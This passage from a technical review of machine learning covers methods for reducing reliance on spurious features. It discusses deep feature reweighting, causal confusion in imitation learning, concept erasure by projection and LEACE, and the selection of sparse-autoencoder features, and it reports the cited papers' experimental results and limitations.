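4. Fit a new readout to this balanced set by logistic regression, with a sparsity penalty.
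5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the weights.

In the balanced set, half the waterbirds are on land and half are on water, so the background alone does not help predict the label. Putting weight on a coordinate that tracks only the background therefore does not improve the new readout's predictions on this set.

The sparsity penalty adds λ·Σ|w_j| to the loss, where w_j is the weight on coordinate j. Moving a weight away from zero adds λ per unit to the penalty, so the weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it lowers the prediction loss faster. A penalty on squared weights barely changes near zero, so it shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero. The sparsity penalty therefore makes the refit a form of feature selection. It also limits overfitting, since the representation has 2,048 coordinates and the Waterbirds validation set only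 about 1,200 photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues choose λ using half of the validation data, then refit on all of it.

They tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up only 1% of the photographs. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are more common when the sentences contradict each other. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic group.

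| Dataset | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: reweighted | Average: ordinary | Average: reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature helps. The strongest competing method was group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on its worst group and needs a group label for every training example. Group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the worst groups of the four datasets, so reweighting did about as well using group labels only for the validation data.

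### Whether the network had learned the bird

The gain suggests that the ordinary network had learned a usable bird feature but gave it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds of the test photographs with plain grey. They also varied how often the backgrounds matched the birds in training.

| Training birds on the matching background | Worst group, original backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
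|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds reached 95.5% accuracy on such images. Even the network trained with a perfect link between bird and background could therefore recognise the birds almost as well, but it followed the background when the two conflicted.

The same thing happened when the researchers reversed the roles and trained networks to name the background, with the bird as a spurious feature perfectly linked to it. Worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on the full pictures and 92.7% without the birds. They also found that a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This additive structure makes reweighting possible, because a new readout can reduce one part's contribution without changing the other's.

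However, these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, before they were fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a new readout on ImageNet features already reaches about 88% on the worst group. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) started a smaller network from random weights. Ordinary training reached 67.4% on the photographs that break the link, and reweighting raised this only to 73.3%. So the 94% in the table shows that fine-tuning on a perfect link did not destroy the bird feature, but it does not show that networks learn core features despite such a link.

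Waterbirds has other weaknesses as a test. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, point out that some of its labels are wrong, and that it is the only one of the four benchmarks whose held-out data have a different distribution from the training data. In its validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on each background. Any method that fits something to that set therefore uses data in which the background doesn't predict the kind of bird, even if the method uses no group labels.

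In a real application, somebody has to know that the background is spurious, label it, and find photographs in which it does not match the bird, because the algorithm does not discover any of this. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all rival methods also need group-labelled data, if only to choose their settings, and that anyone who has such data should also use them to fit the model. This is a fair defence of the method against those rivals, but it does not help a hospital that has not noticed which feature of its scans is spurious.

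### A hard core feature and a perfect shortcut

To test the method without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used joined images like those Shah and colleagues had used to show the simplicity bias. The spurious feature was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half determined the label and came in three versions: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, and a car or a truck.

When the top half of the image matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new readout recovered the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When the match was perfect, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new readout still did well when the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but failed when it showed cars or trucks.

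A control experiment makes the clothing result less impressive. The researchers trained networks on the top half only, so their training images contained no coats or cars, and then fitted readouts to balanced images with both halves. These readouts reached 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothing and 61.4% for the photographs. The networks trained on both halves with a perfect link did no better on the clothing and the photographs, but they did clearly better on the digits, at about 99%.

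A new readout can succeed because the core feature is easy to read from almost any representation, even one not trained for that purpose. The method fails when the core feature is hard and the shortcut is simple and perfectly predicts the label.

Refitting the readout helped only partly in a less artificial test. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture instead of shape when the two conflict. An ordinary network followed the shape in 21.4% of such images. Refitting its readout on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 11 points. Training the whole network on the altered images raised the share classified by shape to 81.4%. The readout accounts for some of the preference for texture, but most of it evidently comes from the representation.

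### Coordinates that mix the lesion and the patch

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied deep feature reweighting to photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant cases did. The researchers pasted patches into some of the malignant pictures to build a balanced set.

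| Group | Ordinary training | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The reported rise in accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% is for the group that did worst under ordinary training. After reweighting, the worst group is instead the benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only to 77.7%. The patch still matters, because accuracy in both classes is more than 12 points higher when it is present. One possible reason is that the patches in the malignant pictures are pasted copies and those in the benign pictures are real, so a network may be able to tell them apart.

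The new readout gave zero weight to 96% of the coordinates for the skin lesions and 65% for Waterbirds. Le and colleagues used heat maps of where in the picture each coordinate responds. They found some coordinates that responded to the patch, which reweighting had dropped, and some that responded to the lesion, which it had kept. Reweighting also kept some coordinates that responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. They acknowledge that such heat maps may be inaccurate and that results from one dataset may not generalize.

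Chew and Wang traced the mixing to the averaging step just before the readout. At that point, a typical image network has a grid of values for each coordinate, one for each region of the picture, and averages over the grid. Suppose the grid has 49 regions, and one coordinate has the value 1 in the 10 regions that contain the bird and in 20 others that contain water, and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 30/49, or 0.61, but for the same bird on land it is 10/49, or 0.20. The bird and the water occupy separate regions of the grid, but any weight on the average applies to both.

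Their remedy replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small attention module computes each region's weight from the picture, and they train it together with the new readout on the balanced data. In the example, weights of 1/10 on the bird's regions would make the weighted average 1 for both photographs.

The experiment measuring this effect used images that joined a digit to a photograph. One half of an image was swapped for the same half of another image, and the change in the network's output was recorded. The core half accounted for 69.9% of the total change with ordinary training, 81.6% with deep feature reweighting and 95.2% with the attention module. It accounted for 95.6% in a network trained on data without a spurious link.

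The gains in accuracy were smaller. On the photographs that break the link, attention raised accuracy from the 75.6% achieved with reweighting to 79.0% for the joined images, and from 73.3% to 74.6% for Waterbirds. Group DRO reached 76.7% on Waterbirds. Attention did not improve on reweighting for coloured digits, where the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels.

### Features that the later layers lose

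A network can also compute a useful feature in an early layer and discard it before the last one. Hameed and colleagues therefore pooled the features of every layer and fitted a readout to balanced data, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature to zero together. They kept the features with the largest weights and fitted a final readout to those.

Selecting features from several layers instead of only the last raised worst-group accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, but lowered it from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The gain on HAM10000 is about as large as the variation between training runs, so there is only modest evidence that later layers discard features that matter. Most of the features selected on HAM10000 came from the deeper layers. When the researchers selected features with unbalanced data,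 more came from the early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there.

### How much of the gain comes from balance

Some studies reported that refitting the readout helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. If so, nobody would need to label the spurious feature. Hill and colleagues tried to explain the reported benefit but ended up disputing it.

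One study varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the training data and the held-out data. To make the comparison fair, the networks without a refitted readout were also trained on the held-out data. Refitting the readout on the held-out data gave clear gains only when those data were better balanced than the training data. The worst-group accuracy of a refitted readout was close to that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance, and the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

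They also explain why two methods without group labels appeared to work. One used half of the Waterbirds validation set, which is already better balanced than the training set. The other, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. An ordinary network's mistakes are mostly on examples where the spurious correlation doesn't hold, so this approximately balances the groups. The weighting assumes that the mistakes come from the spurious feature, but mislabelled photographs also get large weights, which is a problem for a benchmark with label errors.

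Their results make reweighting easier to understand, and it remains useful because balancing only a small held-out set gives most of the benefit of balancing all the training data. But the user still needs a source of balanced data, and how that data is balanced determines which features reweighting keeps.

### Choosing a mask by trying it out

When a user can act and observe the results, those observations can replace the balanced data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies networks that learn to copy an expert's actions from recordings. The outcome is the expert's action, so the causal features are those the expert responded to.

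In their example, a network learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions very well, even in recordings it has not trained on, because the light and the braking always occur together there. On the road, the network fails to brake because it brakes only after the light comes on, which happens only after the car brakes. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on pedestrians to decide when to brake, and it drives well.

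They call this *causal misidentification*, and its symptom is that more information leads to worse performance. They cite other researchers' driving study, in which giving the network the car's past positions improved its predictions of the expert's actions. When driving, however, that network covered about half the distance of the one without past positions (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

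De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem by adding the previous action to the input of five standard control tasks. In three Atari games, they drew it as a small number on the screen. Their remedy has three steps:

1. *Learn features.* Train a beta-VAE on game frames, to get 30 coordinates for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.
2. *Train one policy for all masks.* A mask has a 1 for each coordinate that the policy may use and a 0 for each of the others. At each training step, draw a random mask, multiply the coordinates by it, and give the network both the result and the mask.
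3. *Choose the mask by intervention.* Play the game with different masks and record the total reward. Fit a linear regression of the reward on the entries of the mask, use it to draw more promising masks, and repeat. At the end, keep the coordinates with positive regression weights.

Thirty coordinates have about a billion possible masks, too many to train a separate policy for each, so a single network handles all of them. The regression estimates only 30 weights and a constant. It assumes that each coordinate adds a fixed amount to the reward regardless of the others, but in Pong the position of the ball is of little use without the position of the paddle.

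If an expert is available, the researchers can replace the game's reward with the expert's answers. They pick the situations where policies with different masks disagree most, ask the expert what to do, and prefer the masks whose policies agree with the expert.

On the two tasks without images, the reward-based search found the correct set of causes within tens of episodes. On one of them, a competing method that matches the learner's behaviour to the expert's needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well. In Pong and UpNDown, the policy using the chosen mask did as well as one trained on the same kind of features without the number on the screen, and in Enduro it closed part of the gap. The researchers then replaced the masked coordinates in Pong with random values and decoded the result into pictures. The number changed, while the ball and the paddles stayed where they were. Asking the expert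 worked on the simpler tasks but not on the Atari games, according to de Haan and colleagues because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

They also tested whether the method needs unmixed coordinates by applying a random rotation to the state of a task, which consists of three numbers, one of them the previous action. The average reward fell from −137 to −145 with the reward-based search and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The mixed coordinates H1 and H2 have the same problem.

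### Criticism and successors of the masking method

The method's weakest point is its dependence on unmixed coordinates. Locatello and colleagues showed that a beta-VAE is not guaranteed to separate the true factors. It succeeded in Pong, where the nuisance was a symbol the researchers had drawn in a corner of the screen, but a brake light in a street scene may be harder to separate. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the solution only in simplified settings. Even there, using the beta-VAE's coordinates instead of training directly on the images reduced the reward somewhat.

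*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also objects that the method has to consider exponentially many causal graphs and interact with the environment. The paper instead targets a known problem, that a network given a history of observations often learns to repeat the expert's previous action. A method that targets only this problem can work from recordings alone, but it is less general and the user has to know the spurious feature in advance, as with reweighting.

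In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) also use a mask, but they determine it by varying the state in which the system starts, without querying an expert or using a reward. They prove that, under their assumptions, the method never masks a variable that influences the expert, though it may keep some that do not. The method still requires a disentangled representation, and they demonstrated it on two small control systems.

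Other successors do not look for a single correct mask. *GABRIL* (2025) describes OREO, which groups pixels into objects with a learned code and hides whole objects at random during training so that the policy cannot depend on any one of them. GABRIL uses records of where human players looked to steer the network's attention, and combining it with OREO improves on OREO alone. Gaze is a new source of evidence about what the expert responded to, but experts may also look at things that don't cause their actions, as a driver may when looking at the dashboard.

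*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that each known case of causal confusion has needed either its own fix or the laborious process of repeatedly asking an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. None of the specific fixes has been shown to transfer to another case. It also notes that one earlier paper attributes the problem to the learner's own actions taking it into unfamiliar situations, rather than to causal confusion. The two diagnoses are hard to separate, since in the braking example the shift in situations exposes the wrong feature.

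De Haan and colleagues apply masks while the policy is training, and a recent result suggests that the timing matters. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained small networks on data with many inputs unrelated to the label. On the hardest examples, all 20 optimiser settings gave about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Setting the irrelevant inputs to zero after training left accuracy near 50%. Keeping those inputs but freezing their weights at their random starting values during training raised accuracy to 68–71% with three different optimisers.

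The irrelevant inputs had therefore harmed the network during training by causing it to fit noise. Zhang and Liu point out that the masked network might still contain the useful information, which a new readout could perhaps recover. They did not test this, so the experiment shows a limit of masking without a new readout.

### Projecting out a concept

Sometimes a user wants to remove a particular concept, such as gender, from a representation. The usual approach starts with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the representation. In *iterative null-space projection*, the probe is linear, with weight vector w, and the method replaces each representation z with

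z − (w·z / |w|²)·w.

Projecting a representation z onto the subspace orthogonal to a linear probe's weight vector w removes the part of z that lies along w, so the probe can no longer tell the examples apart. Another linear probe may still succeed using a different direction, so the method trains a new probe on the projected representations and projects again, until no linear probe works. This is a form of ablation, and it assumes that the removed directions encode the concept and nothing else.

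Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption fails even in conditions that favour the probe. They suppose that the representation is already disentangled and that the concept's own coordinates predict it perfectly. Other coordinates can't make the probe more accurate, but it may still use them because standard training also favours a wide *margin*, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples.

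Suppose the main task is to tell teachers from lawyers, and a representation has two coordinates, m and g. m is 1 for a teacher and −1 for a lawyer. g is positive for women and negative for men, and its size varies with how clearly the text indicates gender.

| Person | m | g | m after one projection | g after one projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, lawyer | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
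| Man, lawyer | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, teacher | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

A probe for gender that uses only g is right every time, and its nearest examples lie 1 from the boundary. The probe (m + g)/√2 is also right every time, and all four people lie 1.41 from its boundary. Training for the widest margin therefore selects the second probe, which puts half its weight on profession. This happens because profession and gender are correlated among the people whose gender is least clear, the first and third in the table.

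Projecting out that probe turns m into (m − g)/2. Before the projection, a profession classifier that used only m was always right and ignored gender. Afterwards it cannot classify two of the four people, and it misclassifies a woman teacher with g = 3 as a lawyer because her score is −1. The remaining data lie on a single line, and the next projection reduces everything to zero.

Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the widest-margin probe uses the main-task features if those features separate the concept's classes among the examples nearest to the boundary. The first projection then damages the main-task features in a way that later projections cannot undo, and enough projections can destroy the whole representation.

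### Experiments on clean classifiers

The proof assumes a frozen representation and a probe with the widest possible margin. Logistic regression approaches that probe only after very long training. Hill and colleagues found that refitted readouts were still far from it after ten times the usual number of steps, so the proof alone doesn't establish what happens with ordinary probes.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on three real text datasets and one they constructed. They first built a *clean* classifier, which did not use the concept, by training it on examples that all had the same value of the concept. Removing the concept should not affect such a classifier. They varied how often the concept agreed with the main label, from 50% (no link) upwards.

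On MultiNLI, where the concept was the presence of negation words, projection reduced the clean classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of agreement above 50%. On two sets of tweets, where the concept was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%. On the constructed sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of agreement, and it fell faster at higher levels.

Stopping the removal early does not solve the problem. On the constructed sentences, the researchers could change the concept, sentence length, and see how the prediction responded. The main classifier had ignored length before the removal. With 80% agreement, by the time its accuracy began to drop, changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

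This also undermines *amnesic probing*, a popular test of what a network uses. Researchers remove a concept by projection and, if performance falls, conclude that the network was using it. Here performance fell for classifiers that did not use the concept, so the test would have wrongly indicated that they did.

An alternative is adversarial removal, which trains the representation so that the main classifier does well and a probe for the unwanted concept does badly. It is hard to know when this has succeeded. If profession and gender agree for 80% of people, a probe can reach 80% accuracy by guessing gender from profession, even when no gender features remain. A representation that still contains gender features can give the same accuracy. On MultiNLI, probe accuracy stopped falling at about the level of agreement between label and concept, and the classifier still depended on negation words,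 though less than before. On the other datasets, the classifier's dependence on the concept did not fall significantly, and adversarial training also made a classifier that had not used the concept start using it.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much a classifier depends on a concept by looking at the groups where the usual link between concept and label fails. They compared its accuracy on those groups with the accuracy of a clean classifier, which doesn't use the concept. If the clean classifier scores 80% and the one being tested scores 60%, the *spuriousness score* is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25. They recommend using this score and checking that a removal method leaves a clean classifier clean.

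### Removal without training a probe

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) avoids the widest-margin problem because it calculates the edit from the means and covariances of the data. It makes the smallest average change, in squared distance, after which no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess. On the four people in the table, LEACE replaces g with −m and leaves m unchanged, because profession is uncorrelated with the gender label among them.

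The result is different when m and g are correlated. Suppose each is 1 or −1 and they agree for 90% of people, which is a correlation of 0.8. LEACE sets g to zero and replaces m with m − 0.8·g. A female teacher now scores 0.2 and a male teacher scores 1.8. The average score is the same for women and men, as LEACE guarantees, but each person's score now depends on their gender, which it did not before. The new coordinate measures how much more teacher-like someone is than is usual for their gender, just as N measured how much greener a background was than is usual for the animal.

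LEACE therefore addresses the concern that the probe may find the wrong direction, but a correlated concept still has no purely statistical definition. Removing everything that predicts gender is the wrong way to make a classifier ignore gender, because a legitimate feature can predict it too. Fitting the edit on balanced data, where m and g are uncorrelated, would preserve m, but this again requires having such data. Someone who has it, along with labels for the main task, could also refit the readout directly.

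Kumar and colleagues suggest using pairs of texts instead. A person or a set of rules rewrites each text to change the concept and keep everything else the same, and training then pushes the network to represent both versions the same way. These pairs are the paired data of causal representation learning, and they identify the concept by an intervention on the text rather than by correlation. The method can remove only the aspects of the concept that the rewriting changes. For example, changing "he" to "she" leaves the first names and job histories that also indicate gender.

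## Choosing among sparse dictionary features

Projecting out a concept requires knowing in advance which concept to remove, and fitting a new readout requires data in which the spurious link does not hold. Another approach is to convert the representation into a list of separate features, much like the columns used in classical feature selection, so that a person can remove those that should not matter. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

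### From a mixed representation to a list

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a representation x into a long vector of activations z, one for each feature, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(W(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b.

The function σ sets most activations to zero. Each column of D is a feature's direction, usually with length 1, and the dictionary has many more features than x has coordinates. Training minimises the reconstruction error |x − x̂|² while keeping z sparse. Some versions add an L1 penalty, λ·Σ|z_i|, and others, called TopK, keep only the k largest activations.

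The aim is to undo superposition. The earlier network represents a cow, a boat and a piano in two coordinates. For a photograph containing only a cow, setting the negative readings to zero leaves the activations (1, 0, 0). These activations rebuild the representation exactly and can be read as cow present, boat absent and piano absent. A person names each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

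The training objective does not account for causes or the outcome, so choosing causal features from the dictionary is a separate step. Researchers have proposed several ways to do it.

### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, leave the choice to human judgement. Their method, SHIFT, starts with a classifier built on a language model and with sparse autoencoders for the model's components:

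1. Estimate how much each dictionary feature affects the classifier's loss, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each of these features and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the readout again on the same data.

Setting each feature to zero to measure its effect would require a separate run of the model per feature. Marks and colleagues instead approximate the change in the loss as −a times the derivative of the loss with respect to a, where a is the feature's activation. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature. The estimate is inaccurate in some early parts of the model, so there they average the derivative over ten points between zero and a. The estimates are used to find the features that affect the model's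 output, and a person then decides which of those features should affect it.

The researchers tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. In the training set every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. For the small model Pythia-70M, step 1 returned 67 features, and they judged 55 irrelevant. For Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant.

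| Method | Pythia: all groups | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: all groups | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then a new readout | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Removing single neurons instead | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

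The third row is remarkable because the new readout was trained only on male professors and female nurses. Deep feature reweighting could not have used such data, in which gender predicts the label as well as profession does. SHIFT could, because the features that carried gender had been removed. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features changed almost nothing. The researchers could not tell by inspection which neurons (single coordinates) to remove, so they used the balanced data to choose. Removing neurons still worked badly, because the ones that carried gender also carried profession.

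Marks and colleagues only had to recognise the spurious feature on a list of a few dozen, without knowing it in advance. This was easy because most people would agree that a feature for female pronouns does not belong in a classifier of professions. But someone auditing a skin-lesion classifier would need a dermatologist to judge whether a feature for reddish borders belongs. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may label features differently, and that whatever the autoencoders fail to capture remains uninterpretable.

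### Keeping the classifier's weights away

In *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to judge features because their dictionary has 65,536 of them. The model summarises the ten passages that most strongly activate a feature, then follows a human-written guideline to rate the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". A feature counts as unintended if it has a clear meaning and any rating other than "Yes".

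Deleting the unintended features may not be enough, because others can give the same information away. A recruiter who deletes the gender column still has the name "Alice". Wu and colleagues therefore delete the unintended features from the representation and also train the classifier with a penalty:

cross-entropy + β · Σ_c |θ · w_c|,

where θ is the classifier's weight vector, w_c is the direction of unintended feature c, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A weight vector at right angles to all the unintended directions pays nothing.

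The penalty improved results on all three tasks, which used representations from the model Mistral-7B. For detecting toxic requests, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 40.8 to 50.4, compared with 44.8 for the best rival training method. Accuracy at predicting which chatbot answer people prefer rose from 67.3% to 72.4%, compared with 71.5% for the best rival. For diagnosing a disease from a conversation, F1 rose from 61.9 to 68.2, compared with 65.2 for the best rival, but this lead is not convincing because the scores varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 6.1).

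These tests measure generalisation, and none of them isolates a known spurious feature. The penalty also protects less against reliance on "Alice" than its rationale implies, because it measures the angle between directions, not correlation in the data. If the feature for names is at right angles to the feature for gender, the classifier can put all its weight on names with no penalty.

### Muting a shortcut with fifty labelled images

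A user who already knows the shortcut can find its features with a small labelled sample instead of reading the features. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the layer just before an image classifier's readout. They correlated each feature's activation with the presence of the shortcut in the labelled images, set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero, and passed the decoder's reconstruction to the unchanged readout.

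The labelled images can all come from one class. Fifty pictures of benign skin lesions, half with a coloured bandage and half without, are enough to run the method. Using one class makes sense because the label is then the same in every image, so a feature that tracks only the label cannot correlate with the bandage. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled images per group, using two groups for the muting method and four for the comparison method, deep feature reweighting.

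| Network and dataset | Ordinary | Reweighting | Muting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, skin lesions | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.3% |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 81.8% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6% | 47.0% | 51.6% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 45.6% |

With 200 images per group, reweighting nearly caught up with muting on ResNet50 and beat it on AlexNet for both datasets. So muting is mainly useful when labels are scarce and the network's features separate well. For skin lesions, Ahsan and colleagues always treat malignant lesions with a bandage as the "worst group". Reweighting had earlier made a different group the worst on this kind of data, and a fixed group would hide such a change.

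Passing the reconstruction to the readout after muting features removes both those features and whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends adding only the decoded change to the original representation, h′ = h + D(z′ − z), which keeps the uncaptured part. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose sharply as the first few features were set to zero, so muting probably accounts for most of the gain.

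### Finding what a treatment changed

Features can also be selected as effects rather than causes, as in a randomised trial, where the treatment is known but its effects may not be. In *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) encode a trial's videos or images with a pretrained network, train a sparse autoencoder on the resulting representations, and test which features the treatment shifted.

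The obvious method is to test every feature for a difference between treated and untreated cases, dividing the significance level by the number of tests. This provably fails as the trial grows, because no feature responds to only one property. Suppose a treatment changes grooming, and a feature for lighting also responds slightly to grooming, so the treatment shifts it by 0.1 standard deviations. With 4,608 features and a 5% level, a trial of about 7,700 cases would flag the lighting feature half the time, and a trial of 20,000 almost always. Eventually every feature that responds even slightly to grooming becomes significant, and the list of apparent effects fills with features that mainly represent something else.

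Their remedy, Neural Effect Search, selects one feature at a time:

1. Test all the remaining features, with the usual correction.
2. Among the significant ones, select the feature with the largest estimated effect.
3. Repeat the tests while holding the selected features fixed, by comparing treated and untreated cases that have similar values of them.
4. Stop when no feature is significant.

Once grooming is held fixed, the lighting feature no longer shows an effect. Holding an effect of the treatment fixed can itself create false associations, which the proof has to bound. The proof shows that with enough data the procedure returns exactly one feature per real effect, provided the autoencoder captures the effects and almost separates them. Mencattini and colleagues call this assumption their strongest.

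In simulated trials with photographs of faces, the treatment changed two attributes. As the samples grew, standard tests found both effects but also reported many false ones. When limited to exactly two features, the standard tests usually returned one for the stronger effect and a second feature contaminated by the same effect, while Neural Effect Search found both effects most of the time. The standard tests may be the better choice when samples are very small and effects are weak.

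On the ant trial, with 44 videos and 4,608 features, the method returned two features. One was the best predictor of grooming in the dictionary, and earlier studies had found that the treatment changes grooming. The other responded to a black mark on the background, which was by chance more common in one arm of the trial. A biologist can easily dismiss the mark, and knowing about it could help in designing the next experiment. But the researchers dropped the correction for multiple tests because the trial was so small, which makes chance findings harder to rule out. The grooming feature also matched the human labels only loosely (F1 of 0.398), so they advise against using its activations to estimate the size of the effect. They recommend the method for catching hypotheses that experts missed.

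### Choosing what to adjust for

Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, select features for a third purpose. The topic of a news article may influence both which device people read it on and whether they share it, so a study of the device's effect on sharing has to adjust for the topic, which nobody has recorded. The adjustment needs features rich enough to capture the topic but few enough that similar articles exist among both phone and computer readers. The procedure has four steps:

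1. Convert each text into a vector and train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors, here with 128 features, of which 32 are active for each text.
2. Predict the treatment from the features by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, starting with no features and gradually loosening the penalty.
3. On texts held out from step 2, test whether all 128 features predict the treatment better than the chosen subset does. If they do, go back and add more.
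4. Estimate the effect, for example by matching treated and untreated texts that agree on the chosen features.

The treatment's Markov boundary among the features is a minimal subset that, when conditioned on, makes the treatment independent of all the other features. Steps 2 and 3 use a simple model to look for this subset.

The experiment used real texts with known topics, and simulated treatments and outcomes with a true effect of 2. The table shows the average error of the matching estimates.

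| Hidden topics | No adjustment | All features | Selected features | Treated texts with a match: all features | Treated texts with a match: selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers or not | 0.153 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.3% | 15.3% |
| Religion or not | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.4% | 81.6% |
| Computers, religion or other | 0.157 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| EU laws with several topics each | 0.286 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

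The dictionary features clearly helped. Using the same text vectors without the autoencoder in double machine learning, a standard estimator, did worse than making no adjustment. Selecting among the features did little for accuracy. It mainly allowed far more texts to be matched, but in the three newsgroup settings it also reduced the share of confidence intervals that contained the true effect, from over 90% to between 65% and 77%. For the laws, selection hardly helped even with matching, and a topic model with a similar error kept 21% of the treated texts.

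The procedure selected between 22 and 109 of the 128 features, depending on the simulation. Zhong and colleagues suspect that many features encode the same topic and that the procedure picks different ones each time. When the dictionary had only 32 features, the procedure selected nearly all of them in the harder settings, which suggests that the dictionary was too small.

### Whether the list is the right one

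These methods all assume that the dictionary's features are sensible units to choose from. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. TopK autoencoders were less consistent across runs than L1 autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the representation, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

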